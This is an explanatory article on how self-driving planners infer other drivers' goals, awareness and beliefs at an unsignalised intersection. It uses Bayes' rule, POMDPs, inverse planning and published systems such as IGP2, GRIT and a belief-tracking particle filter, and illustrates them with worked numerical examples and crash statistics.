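# Level-k reasoning and nested intention recognition in driving simulations: inferring other drivers' goals and beliefs at an intersection

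## What a driver at an intersection has to work out

Level-k reasoning and nested intention recognition are two ways to predict what other people on the road will do when those people are also making predictions. In a level-k model, each driver's policy, or rule for acting, is a response to other drivers who are assumed to reason one step less. In nested intention recognition, one driver estimates both where a second driver wants to go and what the second driver thinks the first will do. Game theorists and cognitive scientists developed these ideas, and engineers who build self-driving cars have adopted them.

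Much of the research uses simulators, programs that move model cars around a model road. One experiment, with three cars at an intersection, used a plain two-dimensional simulator called CARLO. Researchers use simulators partly because road testing takes so much driving. *Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that verifying a self-driving system with confidence would take hundreds of millions of miles on real roads. The experimenter also knows what every simulated driver wants and has seen, which isn't possible on a real street, and can check guesses about the drivers against those facts.

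### A bus in Mountain View

On 14 February 2016, one of Google's self-driving cars hit a city bus in Mountain View, California. Google's project, later renamed Waymo, published a rare account of what it thought each side had expected, *Scenes from the streets* (2016). The crash is no guide to how such cars behave in 2026. The car was preparing to turn right off El Camino Real, a wide boulevard. It had pulled over to the right-hand side of a broad lane, as human drivers there do so that others can pass, and had stopped because sandbags around a storm drain blocked its way. It let some vehicles go by, then angled back towards the middle of the lane at about 2 mph and touched the side of a bus travelling at 15 mph.

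The software in Google's self-driving car had detected the bus and predicted that it would yield, because the car was ahead of it. The test driver, watching the bus in the mirror, expected the same. The car hit the bus three seconds later, according to *Google Self-Driving Car Hits Bus in California Crash* (Shepardson, 2016), a news report on the document that Google filed with California regulators. Nobody was injured.

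Google supposed that the bus driver had assumed the car would stay put. This is a guess about the driver's thinking, made after the event, but it is plausible, and the car's own signal may have encouraged the mistake. In a passage of the filing quoted by SiliconANGLE (2016), the car signals a right turn on red before it meets the sandbags. Anyone who relied on that signal would have been right about the car's goal but wrong about its path over the next few metres, because its plan for reaching that goal had changed.

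Google accepted some responsibility and refined the software to reflect that buses and other large vehicles are less likely to yield. As described, the change corrects an estimate of how buses generally behave, but does not address what this particular bus driver thought the car was going to do.

### How often drivers get each other wrong

The most detailed American figures come from crashes that investigators examined on the scene between 2005 and 2007. Choi (2010) analysed them in *Crash Factors in Intersection-Related Crashes*, a report for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. For each crash, the investigators generally recorded one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that made the collision unavoidable. The critical reason was a driver's error in an estimated 756,570 crashes that involved turning or crossing at an intersection. The table shows four of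 those errors as a share of these crashes and as a share of driver-attributed crashes elsewhere.

| Critical reason | Turning or crossing at an intersection | All other crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate surveillance (not looking, or looking and not seeing) | 44.1% | 7.3% |
| False assumption about another road user's action | 8.4% | 2.2% |
| Turning with an obstructed view | 7.8% | 0.0% |
| Misjudging a gap or another's speed | 5.5% | 1.8% |

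The top three rows add up to about 60 per cent. For the driver of the other car, the 44 per cent is a problem of awareness, because they are meeting someone who has not noticed them. Left turns made up about 62 per cent of the intersection crashes.

Choi warns that a critical reason is a subjective judgement and establishes neither cause nor fault. The survey also left out crashes between midnight and 6 a.m., and any crash in which no light passenger vehicle needed a tow. When a driver's view was blocked, the obstruction was usually another vehicle in traffic and seldom a building.

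Newer official figures measure slightly different things. In 2024 police in Scotland recorded "ineffective observation" by a driver, rider or pedestrian in 58 per cent of the injury collisions to which they assigned factors under a new recording system, according to Transport Scotland's *Road safety factors (previously contributory factors)*. That figure covers all roads, rests on the reporting officer's opinion and allows up to six factors per collision, so it can't be compared with the 44 per cent to show a trend. In the United States, 12,036 of the 42,514 road deaths in 2022 involved an intersection or a driveway, according to the Federal Highway Administration's page *About Intersection Safety*. Only 4,204 of the 12,036 happened at intersections with traffic signals.

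Wrong expectations also appear in crashes involving self-driving cars. *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025) traced the behaviour of the conventional vehicles in 15 intersection crashes. It found that the key causal factors were habitual violations and expectations about how others would behave, followed by temporarily blocked views. The sample is small, but this ranking agrees with what happened to the bus.

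### Green and Red

The examples from here on use one imaginary intersection. Green approaches from the south and wants to turn left, to the west. Red approaches from the west, on Green's left, and is going straight east. Green has to cross Red's lane to reach the westbound lane. A building stands on the corner between Green and Red.

The intersection is unsignalised, meaning it has no traffic lights. FHWA includes three types in this category: intersections with a stop sign on at least one approach, those with a yield sign, and uncontrolled ones with no sign, typically on very quiet roads. Green and Red are at an uncontrolled one. Without lights, drivers have to guess much more about what others will do. In *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) adopt a definition under which road users interact when the chance that they will want the same space at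 the same time appears to influence their behaviour. Two drivers on different arms of a signalised intersection usually do not interact in this sense, because one has a green light and the other is stopped at a red.

Road designers try to avoid corners like this one. *Changes in Drivers' Visual Performance during the Collision Avoidance Process* repeats the standard advice that each corner of an intersection should have a triangle of ground free of anything that blocks the view, but here the building stands in the triangle. Green has crept forward far enough to see past it, so Red could now see Green too. But a wall blocked Red's view on that side for the whole approach, and Green cannot tell whether Red has looked since the wall ended. In fact, Red has not. The usual American rule at an uncontrolled intersection is that the driver on the left yields, which here is Red, but the rule doesn't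 help Green if Red doesn't know Green is there.

Suppose Red is 20 metres from the point where the paths cross and is travelling at 8 metres per second, about 29 km/h. At that speed, Red would reach the crossing point in two and a half seconds. Green can measure Red's distance and speed well, but also needs to know three things that these measurements don't settle.

- **Red's goal.** Straight on and left both conflict with Green's turn, and right does not. A driver who means to turn right can still be doing 8 metres per second at that distance and brake gently afterwards.
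- **What Red has seen.** Red either knows that Green is there or does not.
- **What Red expects of Green.** If Red has seen Green, Red may expect Green to wait or expect Green to go.

Red can expect Green to wait or go only after seeing Green, so Red has three possible states of mind: unaware of Green, expecting Green to wait, or expecting Green to go. Combined with Red's three possible goals, these make nine possibilities, all consistent with a car 20 metres from the intersection travelling at 8 metres per second. Some call for opposite actions from Green. Green can go at once if Red is turning right, but going risks a crash if Red is continuing straight and has not seen Green.

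Movement still carries information. Wang and colleagues describe drivers negotiating mostly through it, by speeding up, slowing down or starting to turn, rather than through hand gestures or flashing lights. A single reading of position and speed is a poor guide, but watching for a second or two is much better if Green can turn what it sees into a judgement.

### Weighing the stories

The tool for that is Bayes' rule. Green starts with a belief, a probability for each story, with the probabilities adding up to one. Green then sees something happen. For each story Green asks how likely that event would be if the story were true, multiplies the answer by the story's old probability, and rescales the results so that they add up to one again. In symbols, for a hypothesis h and an observation o:

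P(h | o) = P(o | h) × P(h) ÷ (the sum of P(o | h′) × P(h′) over every hypothesis h′)

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that Green already knows Red is going straight on, so only the three states of mind are left to distinguish. The numbers below are invented. Green watches for one second, and Red holds its speed. Then Green edges forward half a metre, and Red still holds its speed.

| Red's state of mind | Starting belief | Chance that Red holds speed | Belief after one second | Chance that Red holds speed as Green edges out | Belief after edging out |
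|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has not seen Green | 40% | 0.9 | 52% | 0.9 | 79% |
| Has seen Green, expects it to wait | 30% | 0.9 | 39% | 0.3 | 20% |
| Has seen Green, expects it to go | 30% | 0.2 | 9% | 0.1 | 1% |

After the first second, Green can nearly rule out a driver who expects it to go, since that driver would probably have slowed. A driver who has not seen Green and one who has seen it and counts on it to wait would both keep the same speed, so the odds between them stay at four to three however accurate Green's measurements are. Green can tell them apart only once it moves, because a driver who had counted on it to wait would then probably brake, and one who had never noticed it would not.

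### Planning when part of the state is hidden

Green has to act as well as guess, and the standard framework for doing both is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The state is everything about the situation that matters for what happens next. An action is what the planner can do, an observation is what the planner gets to see, and a reward is a score for how well things are going. A POMDP also includes the probability of each next state, given the present state and action, and the probability of each observation in each state. "Markov" means that the present state and action are enough to predict the next state, without the earlier history.

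Tian and colleagues define these terms concretely in their simulator. Each car's state has two parts. One contains its position, speed and heading, and the other contains the point in the lane that the car is trying to reach and the road layout. An action is an acceleration paired with a rate of turn. The reward falls when a car overlaps another car's safety zone, leaves the road, strays into the wrong lane or crowds another car, and rises with speed and as the car gets closer to its target. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and theirs maps the states of all the cars to a single action.

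The inputs to such a policy include every car's target. On a real street, Green can measure the rest of Red's state but has to infer the target. Red's state doesn't include what Red has seen, which may matter more than anything else at a blind corner.

In a POMDP the planner therefore cannot choose actions from the state, because it does not know the state. It chooses them from its belief, which it updates after every action a and observation o:

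new belief in s′ ∝ P(o | s′, a) × the sum over s of P(s′ | s, a) × (old belief in s)

This is Bayes' rule with one step added. Before updating on the new evidence, the planner moves each hypothesis forward in time, because the cars have kept moving while it was computing.

Planning with the whole belief, instead of only the likeliest explanation, changes what Green should do. If a short wait has a penalty of 1 and a crash a penalty of 1,000, turning immediately is worthwhile only when the chance of a crash is below one in a thousand. When Green is 95 per cent sure that Red is turning right, a planner that acts on its best guess will go, but one that uses the whole belief will wait because a 5 per cent chance of being wrong is far too high. The POMDP also assigns a value to edging forward. Moving half a metre barely advances Green, but it let Green distinguish the unaware driver from the confident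 one.

*Integrating occlusion awareness in urban motion prediction for enhanced autonomous vehicle navigation* (2024) simulates a car turning left across two lanes of priority traffic while a stopped vehicle blocks its view. One version of the planner allowed for cars that might be coming through the blocked area, and it approached cautiously. Another, driving much as Red does, treated the road it could not see as empty. It planned to slow down without stopping, had to brake hard when an oncoming car came into view, and stopped 6.4 metres further on than in the other runs.

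An ordinary POMDP treats Red as part of the environment, moving with certain probabilities, but the framework does not supply those probabilities. The 0.3 in the table, the chance that an aware Red holds its speed while Green edges out, depends on what Red thinks Green is doing, which depends in turn on what Red thinks Green believes about Red. Level-k reasoning ends this regress by fixing how many steps of reasoning the other driver takes. Nested-belief models include the other driver's beliefs in the hidden state. The probabilities that involve only Red's goal are easier to estimate, because a driver heading for a particular exit has to slow down and steer to suit it, whatever that driver thinks of anybody else.

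## Inferring where another driver is going

An observer can infer which exit a driver wants from how the car slows and steers. Describing this inference requires four terms that people often use interchangeably. A goal is where the driver wants to go after the intersection, whether left, straight on or right. A manoeuvre is a short, named piece of driving, such as following the lane, giving way or turning. A trajectory is the car's position and speed at each moment. An intention is a goal together with the sequence of manoeuvres the driver plans to use to reach it.

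Published work uses "intention" more loosely. Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti (2026), in *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty*, define a driver's intention as a manoeuvre, namely whether the car will change lanes within the next one to six seconds. *GRAVA* (2026), a paper on training driving models, includes a question about one car's current intention. The answer, that the car is going straight through the intersection at a steady speed, mixes a goal with a trajectory. The distinction matters because goals and movements don't match one to one. A driver may brake before either turn, and Google's car in Mountain View pulled back towards the bus while its goal was still to turn right.

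### Planning in reverse

Planning starts from a goal and produces actions. Inverse planning starts from the actions and uses Bayes' rule to recover the goal:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × ∏ P(action | state, goal)

The ∏ sign means that the observer multiplies the probabilities of all the actions seen so far, each given the situation at that moment and the goal being tested.

Suppose a driver coming from the north watches Green a few seconds before it reaches the intersection. Nothing yet favours one exit, so the oncoming driver gives each of the three exits a probability of one third. Green brakes, then drifts towards the left of its lane. The probabilities in the table are invented.

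| Green's goal | Starting belief | Chance of braking | Belief after braking | Chance of drifting left | Belief after drifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.7 | 0.82 |
| Straight on | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Right | 0.33 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.14 |

Braking nearly rules out going straight but leaves a right turn slightly more likely than a left, because a right turn is tighter and requires more slowing. The drift then distinguishes between the two turns.

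The chances of braking and drifting have to come from somewhere, and in inverse planning they come from a planner. For each goal, the planner works out how good every available action would be for a driver who wanted that goal, counting things like time, comfort and safety. This is the action's value, Q. A softmax rule turns the values into probabilities:

P(action | state, goal) = exp(β × Q(action)) ÷ (the sum of exp(β × Q(a)) over every available action a)

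The rationality parameter is β. At β = 0 the driver picks at random, and at large β the driver almost always picks the best action. Suppose a driver going straight on can either hold speed or brake, and holding speed is worth one unit more. This driver brakes 27 per cent of the time with β = 1 and 10 per cent of the time with β = 2.2, as in the table. An observer who assumes a lower β therefore learns less from any one action. If the oncoming driver kept all the values the same but used β = 1, the inferred probability that Green is going straight on, given that Green brakes, would be 0.19 instead of 0.07.

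### Food trucks

The method comes from cognitive science, where Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) used it in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* to model how people guess what somebody else wants and believes. Their participants watched an animated student leave an office to find lunch. The student could see a Korean food truck but walked past it and around a building to a second parking spot, found a Lebanese truck there, and went back to the Korean one. Participants judged that the student most wanted Mexican food and had expected to find a Mexican truck behind the building.

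The model produces this answer by planning a route for every combination of preferences and starting beliefs, then weighting each combination by how well it explains the walk. Looking at what the student walked towards couldn't produce it, because there is no Mexican truck in the scene. The student's beliefs change along the way with what is in their line of sight, but their preferences stay fixed.

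Over 73 scenes, the model's estimates of the student's preferences correlated at 0.91 with the average ratings of 16 people, and its estimates of the student's beliefs at 0.78. When Baker and colleagues changed the model so that the student always knew where the trucks were, the correlation fell to 0.72 for preferences and about zero for beliefs. When they instead made walking effortless for the student, the correlations were 0.75 and 0.10. A simple formula based on the direction of movement did about as well as the full model on beliefs, at 0.77, but worse on preferences, at 0.62. In a second experiment, 176 people watched someone search for lunch and inferred the locations of three food carts that only the searcher could see. The model's estimates correlated with their answers at 0.91.

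These figures measure agreement with observers. They can't show that the observers were right, because the student was a triangle on a screen.

### Goal recognition for self-driving cars

Albrecht, Brewitt and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving*, applied inverse planning to cars in a system they named IGP2. Their argument for recognising goals is that a planner which detects only the current manoeuvre cannot predict past the end of it. IGP2 first lists the places a car could be heading, using the road layout. For each one it computes two journeys: the best one from the point where the observer first saw the car, and the best one that includes everything the car has done since. The likelihood of the goal depends on the difference between their rewards:

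L(observed path | goal) = exp(β × (reward of the journey as driven − reward of the best journey))

Albrecht and colleagues set β to 1. A goal gets a likelihood of 1 if the car has driven perfectly for it, and 0.14 if the car has lost two units of reward. Multiplying each likelihood by the goal's prior and rescaling gives the belief, which a planner then uses to simulate the next few manoeuvres.

In one of IGP2's four main test scenes, the car it controls (the ego car) has to enter a road while another car slows and stops to turn across the path of a third. A driver going straight on would have no reason to stop, so IGP2 raises the probability that the stopped car will turn. A driver waiting to turn will wait until the third car has passed, which gives the ego car a gap. The ego car finished in 7.2 seconds on average, compared with 9.8 seconds under a planner that predicted every car would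 hold its speed and 12.9 seconds under one that always waited for priority traffic to clear.

The simulation favoured IGP2. The other cars chose from the same list of manoeuvres that IGP2 plans with, and the experimenters supplied the correct manoeuvre with 90 per cent probability instead of using a real manoeuvre detector.

In *GRIT*, Brewitt, Gyevnar and colleagues (2021) tested IGP2 and their own system, also called GRIT, on drone recordings from three German junctions and a roundabout. Like IGP2, GRIT uses Bayes' rule, but it has no planner. Its likelihoods come from decision trees, short chains of yes-or-no questions about a car's speed, lane, angle and neighbours, with weights learned from how drivers bound for each exit had driven. For example, one tree raises the likelihood of going straight on if the car is in the correct lane for it, then cuts that figure by 70 per cent if the car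 points more than 0.05 radians to the left.

A neural network that reads the trajectory step by step was the most accurate overall. GRIT roughly equalled it at two sites and was slightly worse at the other two, and IGP2 was less accurate than both. In 1 to 10 per cent of samples, depending on the site, IGP2 found no plan to the exit the driver took, and so gave that exit a probability of zero. It was also the only system too slow to run in real time. On this evidence, inverse planning is not the best way to predict which exit a car will take, but it produces a plan for each goal, which also gives the planner a prediction of how the car will get there and an explanation that an engineer can check.

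Brewitt and colleagues' GRIT assumes that every nearby car is visible, but a driver can't see them all. *Verifiable Goal Recognition for Autonomous Driving with Occlusions* (2022) extends GRIT to partial observation. Its system, OGRIT, adds yes-or-no questions about whether something blocks the view of, for example, the place where an oncoming car might be. Across the junctions and roundabout in the first test, OGRIT performed nearly as well as a version with access to the hidden information. It took 26 milliseconds on average to make an inference. The neural network was again more accurate.

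Work from 2026 looks at what the planner should do with the answer. Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations*, simulated an intersection where an oncoming car was equally likely to turn left or go straight on. They assume that both drivers plan in response to each other, and a neural network trained in advance supplies 1,000 samples of the other driver's possible goal in about 7 milliseconds. They ran 1,500 trials. The dangerous ones were those in which the other car turned left and got to the intersection first. In these trials the collision rate was:

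- 0.0 per cent for a planner that used the whole belief
- 0.78 per cent for a planner that used only the likeliest goal in that belief
- 17.05 per cent for a planner that ignored the prior and took whichever goal best fitted the movement

The last planner failed because both goals fit the other driver's movement equally well until that driver started to turn, so its choice between them was almost arbitrary. A "collision" here means that the cars came closer than they ever did when the planner knew the true goal, so not every collision was an impact. The simulated driver planned using the same model that the inference relies on, and real drivers may not.

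Jain and colleagues also ran a version in CARLA, a photorealistic simulator distinct from CARLO. They made every left-turning car blue and every other car red, as a stand-in for turn signals. In the dangerous trials, a planner that could see the colour had no collisions, while one that used only movement had a collision rate of 1.57 per cent.

### Braking for some other reason

Green's braking counted as strong evidence against going straight because the table gives a driver going straight only a 0.1 chance of braking. But there is a building on the corner, and a sensible driver slows for a blind corner whatever the goal. If the chance of braking when going straight is 0.6, the same braking and drifting give a probability of 0.20 that Green is going straight, up from 0.04. The formula is still correct, but the state should have included the building.

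Traffic can also make a driver's goal hard to infer. Brewitt and colleagues used a solver, a program that searches for exceptions to a rule, to check whether GRIT, their decision-tree method, always favoured straight on for a car in the straight-on lane. The solver found an exception in which the car was stationary and angled less than two degrees to the left, with another stationary car 33 metres ahead. GRIT gave it an 80 per cent chance of turning left. They consider that reasonable, given the low speed and the angle, but a driver slowing for a queue could look much the same.

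Including traffic in the state helps the observer infer a driver's goal. Brewitt and colleagues proved that, for 44 of the 47 combinations of exit and turn type, an oncoming car never lowers the likelihood that a stopped driver intends to cross its path. But a stopped driver may be waiting for traffic that the observer can't see, so OGRIT distinguishes an empty lane from a hidden one. Kılınç and colleagues found that this distinction also matters on highways. When they hid neighbouring cars at random and filled in the missing values as if the lane were empty, one version of their model got markedly worse as more cars were hidden. It did not when they left the missing values out of the calculation.

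A driver may also brake to let the observer go first. Albrecht and colleagues cover one form of this by adding "stop here" to the list of possible goals once a car has stopped and left a gap. By then, the time when a prediction would have helped most has passed. Recognising earlier that the driver is yielding requires a richer model that can infer a nested belief, in this case what the other driver expects the observer to do.

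### Changing plans and breaking rules

The formula treats the goal as fixed, so old evidence never loses weight. Suppose the observer gives a probability of 0.82 that Green will turn left, but Green then notices that the road to the west is closed, straightens up and accelerates. If the chance of straightening up and accelerating is 0.8 for a driver going straight on and 0.1 for a driver with either of the other two goals, the observer's probability for straight on rises only from 0.04 to 0.25, and the observer still thinks left is much more likely.

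The remedy is to let the goal change between observations. Kılınç and colleagues model these changes with a table of transition probabilities, which they estimate from counts in recorded traffic. Before weighing each new observation, the observer uses the table to shift some probability from each goal to the others, as a POMDP planner moves its hypotheses forward in time.

If Green has a 10 per cent chance of switching goals at each step, split evenly between the other two, the same movement gives a probability of 0.42 for going straight on and 0.47 for turning left. But allowing for switches also makes the observer forget good evidence faster. The recordings are of highways in daylight and good weather, and drivers probably change their minds at different rates near an intersection.

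Even then, the observer has to wait for the car to move differently. *Mind2Drive* (2026) tries to get around this limit by predicting intentions from drivers' brain activity on real roads. Until the movement changes, the observer can protect itself by continuing to plan for the less likely goals. Albrecht and colleagues tested this with a car that slowed as if to leave a roundabout or let the ego car in, then suddenly accelerated straight on. It hit the ego car in 2 to 3 per cent of runs when IGP2 planned only for the most likely goal and trajectory, and never when IGP2 used the full set of probabilities.

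Drivers who break the rules cause a different failure, because their goal may not be among those considered. GRIT considers only exits that a car can reach legally, so an illegal turn starts with a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it. Minor offences can also be misleading. Wang and colleagues describe an experienced driver who wants to go straight through an intersection but is behind a car waiting to turn left. To save time, the driver could cross a solid white line and pass on the right, which looks like the start of a right turn to an observer who assumes that drivers respect the line.

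Rescaling the likelihoods to sum to one hides whether any goal explains a movement well. For example, if a movement has likelihoods of only 0.01, 0.001 and 0.001 under the three legal goals, the first goal still gets a probability of 83 per cent. *Verifiable Goal Recognition for Autonomous Driving with Occlusions* suggests declaring the goal "unknown" when every likelihood is low, but leaves this for future work.

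### Are drivers rational enough?

All of this assumes that drivers act roughly rationally toward some goal. The objection is that much driving is habit and some of it is mistaken, as when people miss their turn, brake late or misjudge gaps.

Baker and colleagues offer two replies. First, moving towards a goal is an ancient skill, and people may well do it nearly optimally even if they choose poorly in laboratory tasks. Second, observers may interpret people as rational even when they plan badly, so the model could be right about the observers and wrong about the people they are watching. The second reply doesn't help an engineer, because a self-driving car that copied human observers would copy their errors. The experiment doesn't settle the first reply either, because Baker and colleagues left five of their 78 scenes out of the analysis when no rational plan accounted for the route.

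Engineers usually respond by assuming that drivers are noisily rational, with β setting the amount of noise. Under the softmax rule, small mistakes are more likely than serious ones, so drifting a little off line is weak evidence against a goal, while driving past the turning is strong evidence. *SocialTraj* (2025) also allows for differences between drivers, since a driver who looks irrational by average standards may be consistently following different priorities. It assumes that more rewarding trajectories are exponentially more likely, then infers from each car's movement how its driver trades off safety, efficiency and comfort, updating the estimate as the car moves.

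The model still needs a suitable value for β, which sets the amount of noise. Baker and colleagues chose β to match their participants' ratings and got 2.5 in one experiment and 1.5 in the other, while Albrecht and colleagues set it to 1. These values aren't comparable because the units of reward differ, and none of them came from measuring drivers. A wrong β can distort the probabilities without changing which goal is most likely. This is a serious problem for a planner that turns only if the risk of a crash is below one in a thousand. Kılınç and colleagues therefore calibrate their model, adjusting its output on separate data so that events it gives an 80 per cent probability happen about 80 per cent of the time.

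The formula also treats each action as independent evidence, as though drivers made a new mistake at every instant. If ten video frames each favour left by two to one, the combined odds are about a thousand to one, even if all ten show the same half-second of careless steering. Kılınç and colleagues, whose recordings run at 25 frames a second, make a similar assumption and acknowledge that it holds only approximately. IGP2 largely avoids the problem because it compares whole journeys.

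A model can capture drivers' habits by estimating its likelihoods from counts of what drivers do, as GRIT does. False beliefs are harder to include. Suppose Red is holding 8 metres per second towards a point that Green is about to cross. An observer who assumes that Red can see Green will consider this a serious mistake and expect Red to correct it at any moment, even if the model includes noise. But Red hasn't seen Green, so Red is driving sensibly for a road that looks empty and will keep going. To predict this, the observer must also infer what Red has seen.

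## Inferring what another driver has seen

Red is aware of Green if Red knows that Green is there. Awareness is one part of Red's belief, and that belief is false if it gives a high probability to something untrue, such as an empty road to the south. Red can be aware of Green and still have a false belief, for example by misjudging Green's speed. If Red hasn't seen Green but slows down because the building might hide a car, Red is unaware of Green but has no false belief.

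### What Red could have seen

Baker and colleagues' model of the student looking for lunch connects the world to an action in three steps. The buildings and the student's position determine what the student can see, what the student sees changes what they believe, and the student plans from the new belief. The likelihood of an action multiplies the three together:

P(percept | situation) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(action | new belief, goal)

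The first factor depends mostly on geometry. An isovist is the area with a clear line of sight from a given point, and the model assumes that the student notices everything inside their own isovist. Green can work out Red's isovist in the same way. While Red was behind the wall, Green was outside Red's isovist, so the probability that Red was aware of Green was zero.

Once the wall ends, geometry only shows what Red could have seen. Drivers miss things in plain view, and looking without seeing is part of the largest category in Choi's crash figures. Hamlet and Crane (2015), in *Joint Belief and Intent Prediction for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles*, allow for this by giving a driver with a clear view a fixed chance, q, of noticing the other car in each tenth of a second. After n tenths of a second, the probability that the driver has noticed is:

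1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose the wall ends 24 metres before the crossing point and Red is now 16 metres from the crossing point. At 8 metres per second, Red has had a clear view for one second. Hamlet and Crane set q to 0.05, which gives a probability of 0.40 that Red has noticed Green. Setting q to 0.15 raises that probability to 0.80, which is the starting belief used below.

### What Red's braking shows

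Red should yield, and would need about 11 metres to stop gently from this speed. Failing to brake at 40 metres would be very weak evidence that Red is unaware, but it is stronger evidence at 16 metres. Suppose Red doesn't brake over the next half-second, and that the chance of this is 0.1 if Red is aware and 0.95 if Red is unaware.

P(unaware | no braking) = (0.95 × 0.20) ÷ (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80) = 0.70

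Red doesn't brake in the following half-second either, and the same calculation, starting from 0.70, gives 0.96.

As with goals, the second update treats the two half-seconds as independent evidence, given whether Red is aware. If an aware driver who missed the first half-second were certain to miss the second, the probability that Red is unaware would stay at about 0.70.

The calculation also assumes that Red's awareness doesn't change. With q at 0.15, an unaware Red has a 56 per cent chance of noticing Green between the first half-second and the second. Allowing for that lowers the probability that Red is unaware from 0.96 to 0.81. The result depends on the starting belief too. With Hamlet and Crane's lower value of q, the probability would already be 0.93 after the first half-second.

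### Seen Green and still coming

So far, every aware driver has meant to yield. But Red may have seen Green and decided to go first, in which case Red doesn't brake either.

One way to describe this difference in driving style is as a trade-off between speed and safety. Cao, Bıyık and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving*, write a driver's reward as:

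α × (efficiency) + (2 − α) × (safety)

Efficiency falls with every moment spent on the road, and safety falls by a large amount in a crash. Drivers with α above 1 are aggressive, and those with α below 1 are timid. Cao and colleagues built a self-driving policy that switches between the two styles. An observer can also infer a driver's style from their movement, as *SocialTraj* does.

In the next table, Green initially gives Red a 0.9 chance of going straight and a 0.1 chance of turning right, out of Green's way. The chance that Red is aware is still 0.8, and one in eight aware drivers does not intend to yield. All the numbers are invented.

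| Explanation | Starting belief | Chance of not braking, each half-second | Belief after two half-seconds | Chance that Red is facing Green | Belief if Red is facing Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on, has not seen Green | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Straight on, has seen Green, will yield | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| Straight on, has seen Green, will not yield | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
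| Turning right | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

The probability that Red is going straight on without having seen Green is now 0.61, compared with 0.96 when Green ignored style and goal. Green can't estimate goal, awareness and style separately, because each changes what the same movement implies about the others. If Green learned that Red was turning right, Red's failure to brake would no longer be evidence about awareness, since a driver turning right has no reason to yield to Green.

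Watching Red hold its speed for longer won't show whether its driver is unaware or refusing to yield, so the odds between the two stay at two to one. Green should wait in either case, but a warning is useful only if Red is unaware.

Green can sound its horn to help tell whether Red is unaware of it or has decided not to yield. Suppose the horn makes an unaware driver brake with probability 0.7 and a driver who has decided not to yield brake with probability 0.1. If Red brakes, the odds that Red had not seen Green rise from 2:1 to 14:1. If Red doesn't brake, they fall to 2:3. The horn also changes what Green is trying to infer, because an unaware driver who hears it and looks up becomes aware of Green.

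A change of speed is also evidence, because a driver who wants to get through first has a reason to accelerate when Green edges forward, and a driver who hasn't seen Green does not. Head direction is useful mainly as evidence of awareness. In the table, seeing Red face Green makes it much less likely that Red is unaware, but it also makes it less likely that Red will brake, because a driver who has looked and still isn't braking probably won't.

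### Heads and eyes

Most measurements of head direction come from pedestrians. Car cameras can estimate which way a pedestrian's head is pointing, and researchers often use this as a substitute for gaze direction. In *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces*, Li, Feng and Krueger (2026) tested how much information this substitution loses. Their 51 participants wore virtual-reality headsets with eye trackers and walked across a simulated shopping street while automated shuttles approached at 15 km/h. A neural network then used two seconds of each of the 537 usable crossings to predict where the person would be two seconds later.

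| Information given to the network | Average error after two seconds | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Movement and distance to the shuttle | 23.9 cm | |
| Adding the best measure of head direction | 23.2 cm | −3.0% |
| Adding the best measure of gaze direction | 23.0 cm | −4.0% |
| Adding facts about the situation, such as whether the shuttle yields | 22.7 cm | −5.2% |
| Adding gaze direction and the facts about the situation | 21.9 cm | −8.5% |

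The largest gain is about two centimetres. A simple label for whether the person was looking at a shuttle, the closest thing here to a measure of awareness, made the predictions about 1 per cent worse. That doesn't show that awareness is unimportant, because the task was to cross in front of shuttles and probably very few participants failed to notice one. For the same reason, we can learn little from the experiment about somebody like Red.

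Gaze was more useful than head direction when the shuttle came from behind at an angle. Some participants turned their heads all the way towards it, while others mostly moved their eyes, so their heads pointed well away from what they were watching. When the shuttle came from ahead, eyes and head were nearly aligned. A car that tracks only head direction could therefore misclassify an aware person as unaware, particularly when it approaches from behind.

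Head direction can be more useful when combined with a measure of how dangerous the situation is. *Pedestrian Path, Pose and Intention Prediction* describes an earlier system (2020) that predicted pedestrians' paths from an approaching car. It used the pedestrian's head orientation, their distance from the kerb, and how far apart the car and the pedestrian would be at the expected collision point. The system fed these into a dynamic Bayesian network, which models how hidden facts and observations affect one another over time. Combining the measurements makes sense because a person who hasn't looked is a danger only if their path meets the car's, and somebody who has looked may still stop at the kerb.

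### Testing the inference at an intersection

Hamlet and Crane inferred a driver's goal and awareness together, from the cars' movements alone. Their program keeps a large set of hypotheses, which they call particles. Each one contains the positions of both cars, the other driver's goal, and where that driver thinks the ego car is. This last entry is left empty if the driver hasn't seen the ego car. At every step the program moves each hypothesis forward, checks whether the ego car is in the other driver's isovist, and gives more weight to the hypotheses that best match the cars' measured positions. It then draws a new set of hypotheses, choosing each with probability proportional to its weight.

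In Hamlet and Crane's simulation, the ego car drives along the main road of a T-intersection at about 30 mph with the right of way. Another car waits at the stop sign, then turns left into the ego car's lane three times out of four and right otherwise. If the program infers that the other driver wants to turn left and believes the road is clear, the ego car brakes hard. Hamlet and Crane compared this program with a planner that braked only when part of the other car entered the ego car's lane, running each version 1,000 times.

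| | Runs in which the other car pulled out dangerously | Collisions | Collisions avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring goal and belief | 417 | 9 | 98% |
| Braking when the other car enters the lane | 404 | 213 | 47% |

The program recognised all 417 dangerous cases. It also raised false alarms in 13 of the 347 runs in which the other driver yielded, because in those 13 the driver noticed the ego car at the last second and braked.

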